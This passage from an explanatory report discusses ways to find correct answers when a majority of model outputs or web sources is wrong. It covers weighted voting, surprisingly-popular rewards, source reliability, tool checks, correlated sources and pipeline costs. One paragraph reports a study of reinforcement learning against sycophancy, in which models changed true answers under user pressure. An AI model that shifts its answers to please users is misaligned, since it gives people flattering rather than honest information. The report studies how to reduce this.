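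*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each response by the model's confidence in its individual steps, which helps when correct reasoning is rarer but the model is more confident in it. This method averaged 29.6% in the same comparison. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, which protects against weak majorities but not against wrong answers that many responses share.

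*The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead trains a model to read several solutions and produce a final answer. The training problems include hard ones that the majority gets wrong, so the method requires known answers to them. On four mathematics competition benchmarks, the trained aggregator beat majority voting by about three to seven points. The aggregator can favor a minority solution because that solution's reasoning is sound, so it should work better for mathematics than for facts such as a composer's birthplace, which offer no reasoning to check.

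*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies the surprisingly popular idea to training. Each response includes an answer and a prediction of how the model's other responses will be split. The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its predicted share. With the Philadelphia figures, this part would be ln(0.35/0.25), or 0.34, for "no" and −0.14 for "yes". Another part rewards accurate predictions.

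The reward was meant to stop a model from changing its answers to please users. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. However, the theory behind the reward concerns whether the model reports what it believes. If the model has learned a popular falsehood from its training data, it will repeat that falsehood when it reports honestly.

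### Weighing sources by reliability

Web pages don't come with predictions of what other pages say, so the surprisingly popular method can't be used on an ordinary text corpus. But developers often know where each page came from, and if sources make independent errors, the weighting formula for models also applies to them. Suppose eight pages support one answer to a two-option question and come from sites that are right 60% of the time, while two pages support the other answer and come from sites that are right 95% of the time. The eight pages have a total weight of 3.2 and the two have 5.9, which makes the minority answer about 14 times as likely to be right as the majority answer. If only one page from the 95% sites supported the minority answer, the majority would narrowly win.

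A developer could use such weights to decide which pages to keep or repeat. They could also put a source label, such as the site's name, at the start of each document so the model can learn which labels to trust. This adds only a few tokens per document. The trust that Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed came from agreement with other training data, so a label would help a correct minority answer only if the labeled source agreed with that data on other questions.

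Checking claims directly gives a better estimate of a site's reliability. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen claims from a site and finds 95 correct, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Checking this many claims per site is practical for a few thousand large sites, but not for the millions of small ones where many rare facts appear. A site's reliability also varies by subject. For example, a local history society's site may be excellent on parish records but poor on medicine.

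### Checking the claim itself

A direct check doesn't depend on how many people or pages support an answer. Calculation works for arithmetic, unit conversions and much computer code. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can settle a mathematical claim if the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds tool-based checks to training on majority answers, so that training doesn't keep rewarding a popular wrong answer. A check doesn't have to be conclusive to change the outcome. Suppose 12 of 16 responses give a wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and only those 4 pass the check. Counting each verified response five times then gives the right answer 20 votes to 12. But the method can only promote an answer that the model sometimes produces.

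Most rare facts can't be proved or calculated, so someone has to look them up. Searching the web and counting the results would only repeat the original vote. To settle a dispute about a minor composer's birthplace, a system would need to find a baptismal record or a biography that cites one. That evidence may not be online, so failing to find support for a claim doesn't show that it is false.

### Counting independent sources

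Twenty pages can amount to much less than 20 pieces of evidence. If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 pages are worth about 1.9 independent ones. Four pages with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 3.1, so a well-researched minority can outweigh a much larger group of reprints. The same correction can hurt a minority. In the earlier example with two reliable pages against eight weaker ones, the minority would lose if one of its pages had copied the other and the eight were independent.

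Models can't be relied on to discount repetition themselves, since repeating a claim swayed every model that Schuster and colleagues tested. When sources conflict, a data pipeline can correct for some of it by counting each MinHash cluster of near-duplicate documents once, but this will miss articles that reword the same press release.

Shared mistakes can reveal some of these hidden copies. Suppose two authors each get a date wrong 10% of the time, and there are 100 equally likely wrong dates. If they work independently, they would give the same wrong date once in 10,000 cases. Several such matches between two sites strongly suggest that one copied the other or that both used the same source. Finding these matches requires some dates that a reviewer has already checked. Common misconceptions aren't evidence of copying, because independent authors often share them.

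### What a pipeline could afford

The surprisingly popular method takes human annotators little time per question. Respondents in one of Prelec and colleagues' studies took an average of 17 seconds to answer a question, state their confidence and predict the vote. If the prediction adds 10 seconds, five annotators who each judge 10,000 items would need about 139 more hours in total. Weighted votes among language models require running every model on every item, but Ai and colleagues report that combining the answers takes only a few seconds of ordinary computing. Test-time reinforcement learning requires much more computation, and Lin and colleagues' experiments used 64 responses per problem at each step.

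Checking every claim in a web corpus is too expensive for most developers. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains one checkable claim per 100 tokens, and each automated lookup costs a tenth of a cent, checking them all would cost $100 million. Checking only the 0.1% of claims on which sources conflict most would cost $100,000, plus the considerable cost of finding those conflicts.

Loss-based filters already produce a shortlist that a person can review when the dataset is small. The hypothetical filter near the start of this report flagged 844 of 10,000 examples. At two minutes each, a reviewer could check all 844 in about 28 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole dataset. If the reviewer made no mistakes, they would remove the same 450 wrong examples as the filter and keep the 210 rare, correct ones that it would have discarded.
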